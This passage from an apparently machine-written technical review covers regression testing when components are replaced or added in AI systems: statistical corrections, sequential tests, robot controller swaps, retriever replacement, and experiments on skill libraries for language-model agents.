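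The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.1%, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.29, and each function needs about 4,260 pairs, or 213,000 in total. With 500 functions, each needs only 5,590 pairs, but the total rises to 2.8 million. The total is therefore large mainly because there are many functions to test, and the correction adds relatively little.

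Testers who can't run more pairs have to accept less sensitivity. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for hidden biases in language models, used a corrected threshold of about 0.1%, and the smallest effects it could reliably detect with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs were 4 to 5 points. The Holm correction can be slightly more sensitive than Bonferroni, with the same protection against false alarms. It compares the lowest p-value with the uncorrected threshold divided by 50, the next lowest with that threshold divided by 49, and so on until one is too high. Its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so it doesn't help when only one function has regressed.

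Pooling all items into one test avoids the correction but can hide serious damage to a single function. Suppose each of the 50 functions has 100 test items. One function has 25 losses and 5 gains, while the other 49 together have 245 of each. The pooled result is 270 losses and 250 gains, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. Tested alone, the damaged function has a p-value of about 0.03%, which is below even the corrected threshold. Kübler and colleagues found in simulations that pooling works best when the damage is widespread, and that a test based on the single largest drop works best when it is confined to one task. The largest-drop test therefore seems better for a new module that might break something unrelated.

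### Stopping early

Testers can save runs by stopping once the answer is clear, but checking an ordinary p-value after each batch makes false alarms more likely. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

One solution is an e-process, a running score that testers may check whenever they like. For example, they could start at 1 and multiply by 1.5 for each loss and by 0.5 for each gain. If the versions are equally good, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same kind of guarantee to evaluate language models with fewer graded answers. Being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence. In this example, it takes eight losses in a row to reach 20, compared with five to detect a regression in a one-sided test of fixed length.

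### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) is the most complete attempt to turn these methods into a regression-testing tool for agents. It estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check if a complex run costs $5 to $15.

The tool returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. It calculates a range of plausible pass rates, then passes the agent if the whole range is above the required rate and fails it if the whole range is below. If the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds on 90% of its runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. A person decides the inconclusive cases, which is better than treating every non-significant result as a pass.

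To compare two versions, the tool reports a failure only if the drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum that the testers choose. However many runs there are, this detects a drop of exactly the minimum size at most about half the time. For example, if the minimum and the true drop are both 10 points, the measured drop will be below 10 points in about half of comparisons. Bhardwaj claims that enough runs raise the probability of detection to at least 90%, which can't be right. Testers could raise it by setting the minimum well below the drop they want to catch.

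Bhardwaj uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to reduce the number of runs. If the required pass rate is 90% and testers want to detect a fall to 80%, a running score starts at zero, and each failure adds 0.69 while each success subtracts 0.12. Testing stops when the score reaches 2.89, which is a fail, or −2.25, which is a pass. By the paper's formulas, this takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with roughly 100 for a fixed-length test. The sequential test treats the required rate as known. For comparing two versions when both rates are uncertain, another of the paper's formulas gives about 215 runs of each.

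The experiments used 7,605 runs, costing $227, to test five models on three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code). In the main comparison, sequential testing stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, a saving of 78%. But every run passed, and an unbroken series of passes always reaches the stopping limit after the same number of runs. The stopping rule therefore determined the saving, which would have been smaller for an agent that sometimes failed. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 22 passes only show that the failure rate is below about 13%.

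Bhardwaj also describes each run by a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool and the length of its answer. A statistical test on the fingerprints reported changes 86% of the time, compared with 0% for tests of pass rates. Bhardwaj presents these figures as detection power, but the experiment contained no deliberate regression and no fall in the pass rate. The 86% could therefore include many false alarms, and 0% was the correct result for a test of whether the agent had started to fail.

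The claimed 100% saving comes from analysing stored runs, which is useful for checking an old version against new rules. But a new version has no stored runs, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that testers must run it to find regressions. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation when the paper appeared.

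## Experiments that replace one module in a working system

Some researchers have introduced changes deliberately, by replacing one module and leaving the others alone.

### Improved modules that made systems worse

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports an early experiment that simulated better modules in the captioning system from the teddy-bear example. The researchers paid online workers to correct one module's output, passed the corrected version to the next module, and asked workers to judge the final captions. Before any corrections, 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 photographs were satisfactory.

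Correcting the objects in the first module's word list raised this to 69.1%. Correcting the activities lowered it to 57.1%, and correcting both gave 68.0%, less than correcting the objects alone. The sentence-writing module couldn't always form a sensible sentence from a corrected activity, and Nushi and colleagues give "A woman holding an office" as an example. Correcting the activities led to a net loss of only seven captions in 1,000, which could easily be chance, so the individual captions are better evidence that a correction can do harm.

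On average, the three modules hardly interacted. Fully correcting the first module added 10.2 points, the second 1.5 and the third 15.8. If these effects added up, correcting all three would give 85.3%, and the measured figure was 86.9%.

Improving one module can make the whole system worse, even when the later modules are retrained to use it. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed this in a system that estimates distances from a pair of camera images and uses them to detect cars. A new distance model lowered the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the car detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8, even after it was retrained to use the new model. The new model was more accurate at close range but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were.

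The score of one of their pedestrian detectors fell more, from 34.4 to 27.6, although the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. Wu and colleagues suspected that the cause was distant pedestrians in the training data, whose distance estimates had become less accurate. Avoiding the regression required changing how the detector was trained. When they removed those pedestrians from its training data, the new distance model raised the score from 30.5 to 34.2.

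Whether a replacement helps can also depend on when developers try it. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system that scored 1.65 points lower after its developers replaced the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro. After they corrected how the system handled multi-turn conversations, the same replacement produced a net gain.

### Replacing one of a robot's four controllers

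Qin and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, on simulated robots. They trained four versions of each of four controllers (reach, grasp, lift and place), changing only the random seed. In the main task, two robot arms fit a peg into a hole.

Each of the 16 controllers first attempted the whole task alone from 100 starting positions. One reaching controller succeeded 88% of the time. No other controller exceeded 32%, and the median was 5%.

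They then built four chains, each from controllers of a single version, and replaced one controller at a time, using the same 100 starting positions. The table gives the success rates for the reaching controller, with the versions labelled A to D and the original chains in bold.

| Version of the other three controllers | Reaching A (5% alone) | Reaching B (3% alone) | Reaching C (27% alone) | Reaching D (88% alone) |
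|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **16%** | 13% | 28% | 68% |
| B | 29% | **19%** | 48% | 74% |
| C | 8% | 0% | **31%** | 77% |
| D | 17% | 12% | 40% | **71%** |

Replacing another reaching controller with D raised a chain's success by 46 to 55 points, and replacing D with another lowered it by 31 to 59 points. But the average of all twelve changes was a quarter of a point, and a test for an average effect gave p = 0.90.

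The average hides the effect because the experiment includes every replacement and its reverse. If each reaching controller contributed a fixed number of points regardless of its partners, replacing A with D would gain as much as replacing D with A would lose, and the twelve changes would add up to zero. The average would be close to zero whether the replacements were harmless or disastrous, so it doesn't measure the risk of any one of them.

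The choice of reaching controller mattered more than the choice of grasping, lifting or placing controller. Averaged over the controllers they were combined with, the best and worst reaching controllers differed by 61.5 points. The gap was between 8 and 16 points for each of the other three types.

Versions trained from different seeds may differ in many ways besides quality, so Qin and colleagues also altered the reaching controller directly. They mixed the weights of controller D with those of each other version in steps of 10%, then tested each mixture alone and in a chain, from 30 starting positions. Mixtures near the middle almost always failed, both alone and in the chain. Over all 33 points, the correlation between success alone and success in the chain was 0.94. This is good evidence that a very poor reaching controller ruins the chain, but weaker evidence that a solo test can detect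 a small decline, because many of the mixtures were completely broken and any reasonable test would have separated them from the working ones.

### Door opening and the tasks that showed nothing

Peg insertion was one of seven tasks. In another, picking up a single object, all 16 controllers succeeded every time on their own, so no replacement could lower the success rate. In four more, including stacking and nut assembly, every controller failed every time. Qin and colleagues tried longer training and different rewards on the stacking task, but never did better than one success in 30.

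The seventh task, opening a door, was added to see whether the result would repeat. Run alone, one grasping controller succeeded in 73.3% of 30 attempts, and the other three succeeded in at most 3.3%. A chain that had never opened the door succeeded 83.3% of the time once it had the most successful grasping controller. Only this chain clearly showed the effect. Two others already succeeded on every attempt, and in the fourth the differences were small enough to be chance.

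The same failing chain still never opened the door when given a placing controller that succeeded 80% of the time on its own. Qin and colleagues conclude that a good controller helps only if the chain gets far enough to use it. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), a paper on checking modular agents, similarly treats a module's importance as unresolved if replacing it with a perfect one changes nothing, because a later module may be ignoring the improvement. Testers can also miss regressions this way. A chain that always fails has no successes to lose, so testers who try a new module only in a system that already performs poorly could wrongly conclude that the module is harmless.

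### Changes in behaviour as a warning sign

Testers could save work by measuring how differently the new module behaves and retesting only if the difference is large. Qin and colleagues compared each peg-insertion controller's actions with those of the other versions. Reaching controller D, the only one that mattered much, had the third most unusual actions of the four. The most unusual was B, which succeeded 3% of the time.

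They also checked whether D moved more smoothly, took a shorter path or finished in a wider range of positions, but D wasn't the extreme case on any of these measures. They did not establish why D was better. A more direct test would be to start the later controllers from the positions where D finishes and count how often they succeed.

Language-model agents can also behave very differently with few changes in the result. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, interrupted coding agents partway through a task and let a different model continue from the same point. As a control, the original model also continued from there. The new model's sequence of commands differed from the original run's by 61% to 94%, depending on the condition, and the control's by 16% to 67%. Only five of about 360 switches changed whether the agent solved the task, and none of the control runs did. The models rarely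 solved these tasks, so few switches could have turned a success into a failure.

Gonuguntla also used stored runs of the two models to try to predict the results of switching, without running the combination. The method was wrong in all five cases where it predicted a success or a success occurred. Five cases is a very small sample, but stored runs have the same limitation as recorded tool responses.

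### The Hybrid Selector

Qin and colleagues propose a method that uses solo tests to decide when to test the whole chain. Given an old controller and its replacement, the Hybrid Selector works as follows:

1. Compare the success rates of the two controllers when each attempts the task alone.
2. If they differ by 10 points or more, skip the chain test. Accept the new controller if it scored higher and reject it if it scored lower.
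3. If they differ by less than 10 points, run the chain with the new controller from 100 starting positions. Accept the controller unless the chain's success rate falls by more than 5 points.

For example, suppose the developers want to replace version A of the reaching controller with version B in the chain made of version A controllers. Alone, A succeeds 5% of the time and B 3%. The difference is only 2 points, so they run the chain with B. The chain's success rate falls from 16% to 13%, which is within the 5-point tolerance, so they accept B.

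To judge such decisions, Qin and colleagues labelled each of 48 possible peg-insertion updates a regression unless it raised the chain's measured success rate, so a tie counted as a regression. By this standard, accepting B was wrong.

This is also why a full retest can disagree with the label. The retest runs the chain for every update but allows the same 5-point drop, whereas any drop is labelled a regression. The full retest accepted 12 of the 24 updates labelled as regressions, and the largest drop among those 12 was 5 points.

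The published success rates are detailed enough to reconstruct all 48 decisions:

| Method | Agreement with the label | Regressions missed (of 24) | Drops of more than 5 points missed (of 12) | Chain tests run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo tests only | 75% | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Hybrid Selector | 81.25% | 9 | 0 | 24 |
| Full retest | 75% | 12 | 0 | 48 |

The Hybrid Selector's lead over the full retest comes from three updates. In each, the solo score fell by at least 10 points, so the selector rejected the new controller without testing the chain. The chain's success had fallen by 2, 3 and 4 points, so these rejections counted as correct under the label. A full retest would have accepted all three updates because the drops were within its tolerance. The difference between the two methods was not significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.25).

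A 2-point drop is well within the noise, so calling it a regression means very little. The chain made entirely of version B appears four times in the results, once for each phase. Its success rates from the same 100 starting positions were 19%, 36%, 37% and 28%, a range of 18 points with no change to the system. A wider margin, which sends more updates to a chain test, even lowered the Hybrid Selector's agreement with the label, to 77.1%.

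In an earlier version of the experiment, with only 30 runs per test, the full retest agreed with the label 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the Hybrid Selector. With 30 runs, the smallest possible drop is 3.3 points and the next is 6.7, so few drops fall within the tolerance and the full retest rarely disagrees with the label. Qin and colleagues deserve credit for repeating the experiment and explaining why the result reversed.

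When the label came from different runs than the ones the methods used, the Hybrid Selector agreed with it 68.8% or 77.1% of the time, depending on which half of the runs supplied the label. The full retest agreed with it 64.6% or 75.0% of the time, and solo tests alone 70.8% or 72.9%, so the ranking of the methods is not secure.

The Hybrid Selector caught every drop of more than 5 points in the chain's success while running half the chain tests. Solo tests alone missed three of these drops, all from replacing lifting controller B, which had never completed the task alone. Its replacements succeeded alone between 0% and 6% of the time, so they looked no worse, but the chain's success fell by 15, 20 and 29 points. The Hybrid Selector caught these drops because the solo scores were too close to rely on.

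Including the solo tests reduces the saving from half to one sixth. Testing 16 controllers alone took 1,600 runs, which brings the Hybrid Selector's total to 4,000, compared with 4,800 for the full retest. If developers have one new controller and one chain that uses it, a solo test takes as many runs as the chain test it might replace. The method saves runs when many chains use the same controller, because they can all share one solo test.

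As expected, selecting tests by changed file did not help. When Qin and colleagues tried it, checking the source code selected none of the 48 updates, and checking the weight files selected all of them.

### Replacing a search engine

E5 did much better than BM25 overall but failed on some questions where BM25 had succeeded, and other neural retrievers also lost some of BM25's successes. Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25 with each of three neural retrievers (E5, BGE and SPLADE) on three collections of questions. They varied the number of passages retrieved from 1 to 50, which gave 45 comparisons. In all 45, the new retriever found a relevant passage for more questions than BM25 did, but missed some questions for which BM25 had found one.

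With a single passage, the new retrievers failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions on which BM25 had succeeded. With ten passages, they failed on 1.9% to 12.4%. These rates depend on what counts as success. HotpotQA, one of the collections, has questions that require facts from more than one article. If finding any one relevant passage was enough, the failure rate with ten passages was about 2%, but if the retriever had to find all the relevant passages, it was 12% to 17%.

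Irankhah and Arif also made small changes to BM25's own settings. These broke 20 and 23 of its 1,600 successes on the Natural Questions collection, while the new retrievers broke between 63 and 97. A new retriever was sometimes more likely to fail on questions where BM25 had only narrowly succeeded. On a collection of financial questions, BGE failed on 3.6% of the questions for which BM25 had ranked a relevant passage first, and on 20% of those for which BM25's highest-ranked relevant passage was in sixth to tenth place. On Natural Questions, the failure rates differed little.

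Developers can avoid some of these losses by keeping the old retriever alongside the new one. When Irankhah and Arif filled the ten places by alternating between BGE and BM25, the number of broken HotpotQA questions fell from 143 to 40, and the overall gain rose slightly. On Natural Questions, the same method halved the losses but also reduced the gain. Keeping all ten passages from each retriever prevents every loss of this kind, but the language model then has to process up to 20 passages.

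Losing a passage doesn't always turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Irankhah and Arif gave a language model with 7 billion parameters the passages from BM25 and BGE for the 143 HotpotQA questions that BGE had broken. The model had already answered 119 of them wrong with BM25's passages. It answered the other 24 correctly with BM25's passages but got them all wrong with BGE's.

For comparison, they checked 143 of the 6,341 questions on which both retrievers had found a relevant passage. Nine answers (6.3%) went from right to wrong there too. At that rate, about 400 answers would be lost across all 6,341 questions, far more than the 24 that followed a lost passage. The corresponding estimates for E5 and SPLADE are about 80 and 460. These estimates come from very small samples, and other answers improved, but they suggest that testing the retriever alone would miss most of the wrong answers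 caused by replacing it. One possible reason is that the irrelevant passages returned by stronger retrievers mislead language models more than those returned by weaker ones, as *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found.

### Replacement compared with addition

These experiments don't settle what happens when developers add a module. The Hybrid Selector compares a new controller with the one it replaces, but an added controller has no predecessor. Qin and colleagues' chains run in a fixed order, so a new controller can't take over another controller's job, as it could in a system that chooses among its skills. *Policy Compatible Skill Incremental Learning via Lazy Learning Interface* warns that when a robot's set of skills changes, the policies that use those skills may no longer be compatible with it.

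The robot experiments are limited even as tests of replacement. They used one simulator and 16 controllers per task, and only peg insertion properly tested the Hybrid Selector. Qin and colleagues also trained every version from scratch. Developers more often continue training the old version, which would probably produce smaller changes. Smaller changes should do less damage, but they are also harder to detect with 100 runs.

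Controlled replacements are scarce for language-model agents as well. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, reviewed 348 studies and examined 94 comparisons in detail. Only 33 measured whether the agent completed its task after the replacement, and only nine of those clearly held constant how the agent responded to the component's decisions. In two of the nine, the component's own score and the agent's results moved in opposite directions. For example, one version of a component chose the relevant data fields more accurately than another (0.75 versus 0.59 on a standard measure), but the agent gave fewer correct answers with it (56% versus 71%). Zhang and Chang selected these comparisons for their purposes, so two in nine does not estimate how common this is.

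### Does predictability count against emergence?

Success at peg insertion isn't an emergent property of the chain by Porter and colleagues' definition, because the reaching controller D can do the whole task alone. It succeeded 88% of the time on its own, more often than any chain that included it in the single-controller swaps (55% to 83%), so handing over to the other controllers lowered the success rate. A solo score can only help predict how well a chain will do if the module can attempt the whole task. A retriever can't answer a question alone, so testers have no equivalent test for it.

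Philosophers call a property of a whole strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the parts and the laws governing them. They call it weakly emergent if the deduction is possible but may require simulating the whole system. Qin and colleagues' simulator computes every result from the controllers and the physics, so nothing in it can be strongly emergent, however well the solo scores predict the results. Their results are relevant to the more practical claim that developers learn little about the whole by testing its parts.

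That claim is false for the reaching controller. Its four versions rank in the same order (D, C, A, B) whichever partners they have, and also when scored alone. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing which language model to use for each step of a system. The method assumes this kind of consistency, and also that improving one step never harms another. If both assumptions hold, developers can choose the best model for each step separately and still get the best system. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions sometimes fail, but their method still improved results in their experiments.

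Among the lifting controllers, by contrast, version B never succeeded alone but was the best or joint best with all four sets of partners. Its value was therefore fairly consistent, and the solo test failed to measure it because a controller can be good at lifting and still be unable to insert a peg without help. A better test of the lifting controller alone might have predicted the chain's success without running the chain.

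Grasping controller C is a stronger candidate for a real interaction because it was the best of the four with partners from version D (83%) and the worst with partners from its own version (22%). The door task provides another candidate. Three reaching controllers could each open the door alone at least 96.7% of the time. The chains built from two of those versions always succeeded, but the chain built from the third succeeded only 36.7% of the time. Ranking the reaching controllers by solo score would not have predicted this gap.

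The grasping result could still be partly noise, given how much the unchanged chain varied. A more direct test would be to replace two controllers at once and calculate the interaction effect. Qin and colleagues did run chains with two and three replacements, but reported the results as group averages. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate the interactions from those runs.

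## Experiments that add skills and tools to language-model agents

A harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent. It supplies the tools, manages the files and controls what text the model receives. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describe harnesses that load skills the way Anthropic's do. The prompt always contains each skill's description, but the model receives the full instructions (the body) only if it calls the skill. These harnesses include Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi.

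Developers can safely skip the tests on which the agent ignores the new skill only if the skill's description, without its body, cannot change the result.

### Gains and losses on office tasks

Tank and Nama tested this on 486 office tasks. In 94 of them, from the OfficeQA-Pro benchmark, agents answered questions about US Treasury documents. In the other 392, from SpreadsheetBench, they edited workbooks. The three agents were MiniMax-M2.7 in the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

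Each agent first attempted every task without skills. Tank and Nama extracted recurring errors from these runs and gave them to three skill-writing tools (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and their own), which produced libraries of 3 to 23 skills. The agents then repeated the benchmarks with each library. Testing three agents under four conditions took 5,832 runs. Because the skills came from errors on the same benchmarks, the gains may be larger than they would be on new tasks.

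The table sums the results for the three libraries. The last column gives regressions as a share of the tasks the agent solved without skills.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks on which the agent opened a skill | Gains | Regressions | Share of solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA-Pro, MiniMax-M2.7 | 73–91% | 45 | 31 | 22% |
| OfficeQA-Pro, GPT-5.4-mini | 99–100% | 44 | 37 | 24% |
| OfficeQA-Pro, Sonnet 4.6 | 34–45% | 33 | 13 | 6% |
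| SpreadsheetBench, MiniMax-M2.7 | 5–14% | 155 | 115 | 15% |
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4-mini | 0–1% | 88 | 73 | 9% |
| SpreadsheetBench, Sonnet 4.6 | 49–81% | 188 | 55 | 7% |

These add up to the 553 gains and 324 regressions mentioned earlier. Gains outnumbered regressions in all 18 comparisons (three agents, three libraries, two benchmarks), but each comparison had between 2 and 41 regressions. The number of gains alone could be misleading. For Sonnet 4.6 on OfficeQA-Pro, the library with the fewest gains (10) gave the best overall result because it had only 2 regressions, while the library with the most gains (12) had 7.

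### Three proposed causes

Tank and Nama compared the logs of failed runs with those of the earlier successful runs and proposed three ways a skill can cause a regression.

Tank and Nama use "skill-description osmosis" for cases where a skill's description changes the agent's behaviour although the agent never calls the skill. One task asked for a moving average of the US customs-duty rate for 1939 to 1941. Without skills, Sonnet 4.6 answered 37.708%, which was close enough to the correct 37.7%. With each of the three libraries installed, it answered 38.757% without calling any skill. Tank and Nama think the words "revised" and "customs" in some descriptions led the agent to use a revised figure.

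In another case, MiniMax-M2.7 had to extract "the number of the last day" from a list of dates. Without skills, it correctly wrote 10, the day of the month. With each library, it wrote 45301, Excel's internal number for that date, again without calling a skill. One of the skill descriptions was about number formats.

"Grounding displacement" means that a skill's procedure leads the agent to the wrong input, such as the wrong table or year. When asked how much US public-works spending changed between 1934 and 1946, MiniMax-M2.7 originally found figures of $549 million and $407 million and answered $142 million. With one skill library, it called two skills, took the 1934 figure to be $949 million, and correctly subtracted to get $542 million.

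"Verification displacement" means that following a skill's procedure stops the agent from checking its answer as it otherwise would. One task asked for the average growth of judicial branch spending and two numbers describing a trend line. With one library, the agent got the trend line right but gave the growth as 2.87% instead of 2.81%, and didn't catch the mistake. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a clearer example from other tasks. A skill ended with an instruction to commit and document the work, so the agent stopped there instead of validating the work as it did without the skill. Its pass rate was 100% without the skill and 80% with it, the only drop among the study's 49 tasks.

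Tank and Nama attributed 59 of the 81 regressions on OfficeQA-Pro to grounding displacement, 14 to osmosis and 3 to a mixture of grounding and verification displacement. The other 5 fitted none of these categories. Their categories for spreadsheets were coarser and left 95 of the 243 regressions unexplained.

### How many losses did the skills cause?

The causes are uncertain because one author assigned them all and the categories overlap. On one question that asked for an absolute percentage change, an agent with skills answered −4.816% instead of 4.815%. Tank and Nama use this to illustrate an unchecked answer but counted it as grounding displacement. In the public-works example, the wrong figure differs from the right one by a single digit, so a misreading could explain the error equally well.

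A more serious problem is that Tank and Nama ran each condition only once, even though results change between identical runs. GPT-5.4-mini almost never opened a skill on the spreadsheet tasks, so those runs came closest to repeating the no-skill condition. It still failed 9% of the tasks it had solved without skills. Either the skill descriptions caused these failures or many of them would have happened on any second attempt. Sonnet 4.6 opened skills on 49% to 81% of the spreadsheet tasks but failed only 7% of those it had solved before. Chance may therefore explain a large share of the 324 regressions, although the agents could also differ in consistency.

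Tank and Nama found that most of the spreadsheet gains for MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.4-mini also occurred when the agent had called no skill. They conclude that skill descriptions help more often than they harm. One objection to this conclusion is that an agent can also succeed by chance on a second attempt.

Tank and Nama argue that chance would not produce the same wrong customs-duty rate, to three decimals, with three different libraries. But they compared all three with a single run without skills. If the agent usually answers 38.757% and happened to answer 37.708% once, the results would look the same. The matching words in the descriptions are suggestive, but they looked for those matches after seeing the error.

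Repeating the no-skill condition would settle this. If the agent attempted the customs-duty task another 20 times without skills and never gave the wrong answer, its error rate would be below about 14%, with 95% confidence, and the chance of three errors in a row would be at most about 0.3%. If it gave the wrong answer, 38.757%, in most of those runs, the original success was luck.

Running every task once more without skills would take 1,458 runs and show how many regressions to expect when nothing has changed. If about 11% of the previously solved tasks failed in this rerun, matching the overall rate with skills, the regression count would not be evidence that skills cause harm. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses a similar design, with five or ten runs per task without skills and five with them.

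To find out whether the description or the body was responsible, Tank and Nama recommend comparing no library, descriptions only, and descriptions with bodies. A repeated control would not show this. Adding a condition with irrelevant text of the same length would show whether the wording mattered or only the length of the prompt.

Some of the spreadsheet regressions were grading errors. One task asked for a list of entries beginning with "PK". The agent wrote a correct formula both with and without skills, but with skills it used an Excel function that the grader couldn't calculate, so the grader marked all nine cells wrong. Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions to this problem. They also rechecked 663 failed runs in which the agent had skills and used formulas, and found that 226 were correct.

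Only three net effects remained significant after correction for 18 comparisons, and all three were improvements of 11 to 12 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that skills can help, but it doesn't establish how many working tasks the skills broke.

### Repeated runs on SkillsBench

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested hand-written skills on 87 tasks using 18 combinations of model and harness, with three runs per condition. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% but lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks. Li and colleagues found that some of the harmful skills prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure or replaced a better method that the agent would have chosen on its own.

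Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked whether such losses were real. They analysed 8,769 public runs from the benchmark, covering 83 tasks. For each task, they shuffled the "with skills" and "without skills" labels among runs by the same agent, and compared the real difference with the differences after shuffling. After correcting for the number of tasks, they found a significant gain on 30 tasks and a significant loss on none.

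The skills could still have done harm, because with at most three runs per condition, the test could detect only losses larger than about 24 to 30 points on a task. For a more sensitive test, Zhang and Long used some of the runs to find combinations of agent and task on which skills appeared to do harm, then checked those combinations in runs they had set aside. In those runs, skills lowered the score by 6.9 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.9.

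This is better evidence of real losses than a count of changed results, because chance failures in the first group of runs would not recur in the second. It shows that some tasks were harmed, but not which ones. The baseline was also imperfect. In four of the six no-skill runs for which Zhang and Long had records, the OpenHands harness put 48 built-in skills into the prompt.

They also tested a rule that skips the skills when an agent already does well without them. In a replay of stored runs, the rule appeared to raise scores by 1.7 to 2.8 points. But when they shuffled the labels, which removed any real effect of the skills, the apparent benefit grew to between 3.5 and 6.1 points. The rule used the same lucky results twice, first to decide that an agent didn't need the skills and then as the agent's score without them. On new runs, the rule did not significantly improve scores.

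### ASSAY

*Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents ASSAY, a method intended to estimate which skills harm which tasks. The paper's "skills" are mostly short rules that an agent derived from earlier tasks. Their full text is always in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether to load them.

ASSAY works as follows:

1. Make 12 random selections from the library, each including any given skill with a probability of 40%.
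2. Run the agent on 15 development tasks with each selection, which takes 180 runs.
3. For every skill and task, subtract the success rate without the skill from the success rate with it.
4. Use these estimates to rewrite skills that seem to help on some tasks and harm others, and remove those with little effect.
5. For each new task, find the eight most similar development tasks and leave out any skill whose predicted effect is worse than −10 percentage points.

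One rule required the agent to check that names matched its contacts before requesting money. The rule's estimated effect was +50 points on a task about shared expenses and −67 points on a task that used only one app. Its average effect was −3 points, so it would have appeared nearly harmless in a test that measured only the average.

Wang and colleagues tested ASSAY on AppWorld, a simulation of apps for shopping, payments and email. On its 417 harder tasks, GPT-5.1 succeeded 52.5% of the time without skills, 49.9% with an uncurated library and 66.4% with ASSAY. The drop with the uncurated library is only 11 tasks and could easily be chance. The improvement with ASSAY is much larger, but the overall rate of 66.4% is inconsistent with the published rates for the three levels of difficulty (88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3%), which are all higher.

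The masking in step 5 accounts for only part of the benefit. On the easier test set, five hand-written templates added 6 points, changes to the library added 2, and masking added 7.5. To check whether the shorter prompt explained the gain from masking, Wang and colleagues instead removed the skills with the best predicted effects. Performance fell by 4.7 points, which is evidence that the predictions are somewhat informative.

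The estimates for individual skills are much weaker, and they don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills had estimated effects that varied by more than 40 points across tasks, but Wang and colleagues' simulation shows that, with 12 selections, almost 100% of skills with no effect would also exceed that threshold. They calculate that 50 selections would give a 98% chance of detecting a 30-point effect, compared with 38.5% for 12, and would require 750 runs on the same 15 tasks.

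### GRASP

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tests each change to an agent's skill library before accepting it. The library starts empty, and a language model proposes skills after each batch of tasks. GRASP tries each proposal on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had passed and half of which it had failed. It also reruns those tasks with the current library, so the comparison doesn't rely on old results.

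Let F₀ be the number of previously failed tasks that the current library now passes, and R₀ the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. F and R are the same counts for the proposed library. GRASP accepts a proposal only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

For example, suppose the current library passes 4 of the 18 previously failed tasks and fails 2 of the 18 previously passed ones. A proposal that passes 9 of the first group and fails 3 of the second would pass 4 more tasks overall, but GRASP would reject it because it fails more of the previously passed tasks than the current library does.

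Moll and colleagues tested GRASP mainly on MedAgentBench, where agents look up and update simulated patient records. With the model gpt-oss-120b, accuracy was 40.6% without skills and 88.8% with GRASP. When they accepted every proposal without testing it, accuracy was 63.5% with four proposals per batch and 40.1% with one. When they ran the probe but ignored its results, accuracy was about 70%, so the benefit came from using the results and not simply from more computing time.

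The limit on regressions affected accuracy less than the test as a whole did. Removing the limit (R ≤ R₀) lowered accuracy by 7 points, to 81.8%, but Moll and colleagues trained only three libraries without it. They measured final accuracy, which shows the limit's overall benefit but not how many old functions it protected.

A probe this small can easily miss a regression. If a new skill breaks 5% of the tasks that used to work, there is a 40% chance that none of them is among the 18 in the probe (0.95¹⁸). The condition also limits only the number of failures, so a proposal can still meet it by breaking one task and repairing another. The probe also requires many runs, about 411 for each batch of 48 tasks.

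It also protects only the kind of task it contains. On another medical benchmark, FHIR-AgentBench, gpt-oss-120b scored 51.5% without skills. With skill libraries that GRASP had built for three other benchmarks, it scored between 45.7% and 48.3%. The differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, but Moll and colleagues plausibly suggest that the skills lowered the scores by describing a way of calling tools that doesn't work on the new benchmark.

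### Adding more skills and tools

A new skill can also make the agent less likely to use an old one. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested models with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, only one of which suited the task. Models chose the right skill less often as the library grew, with most of the decline between 1 and 10 skills, especially for weaker models. When they failed to choose the right skill, they usually called none rather than the wrong one.

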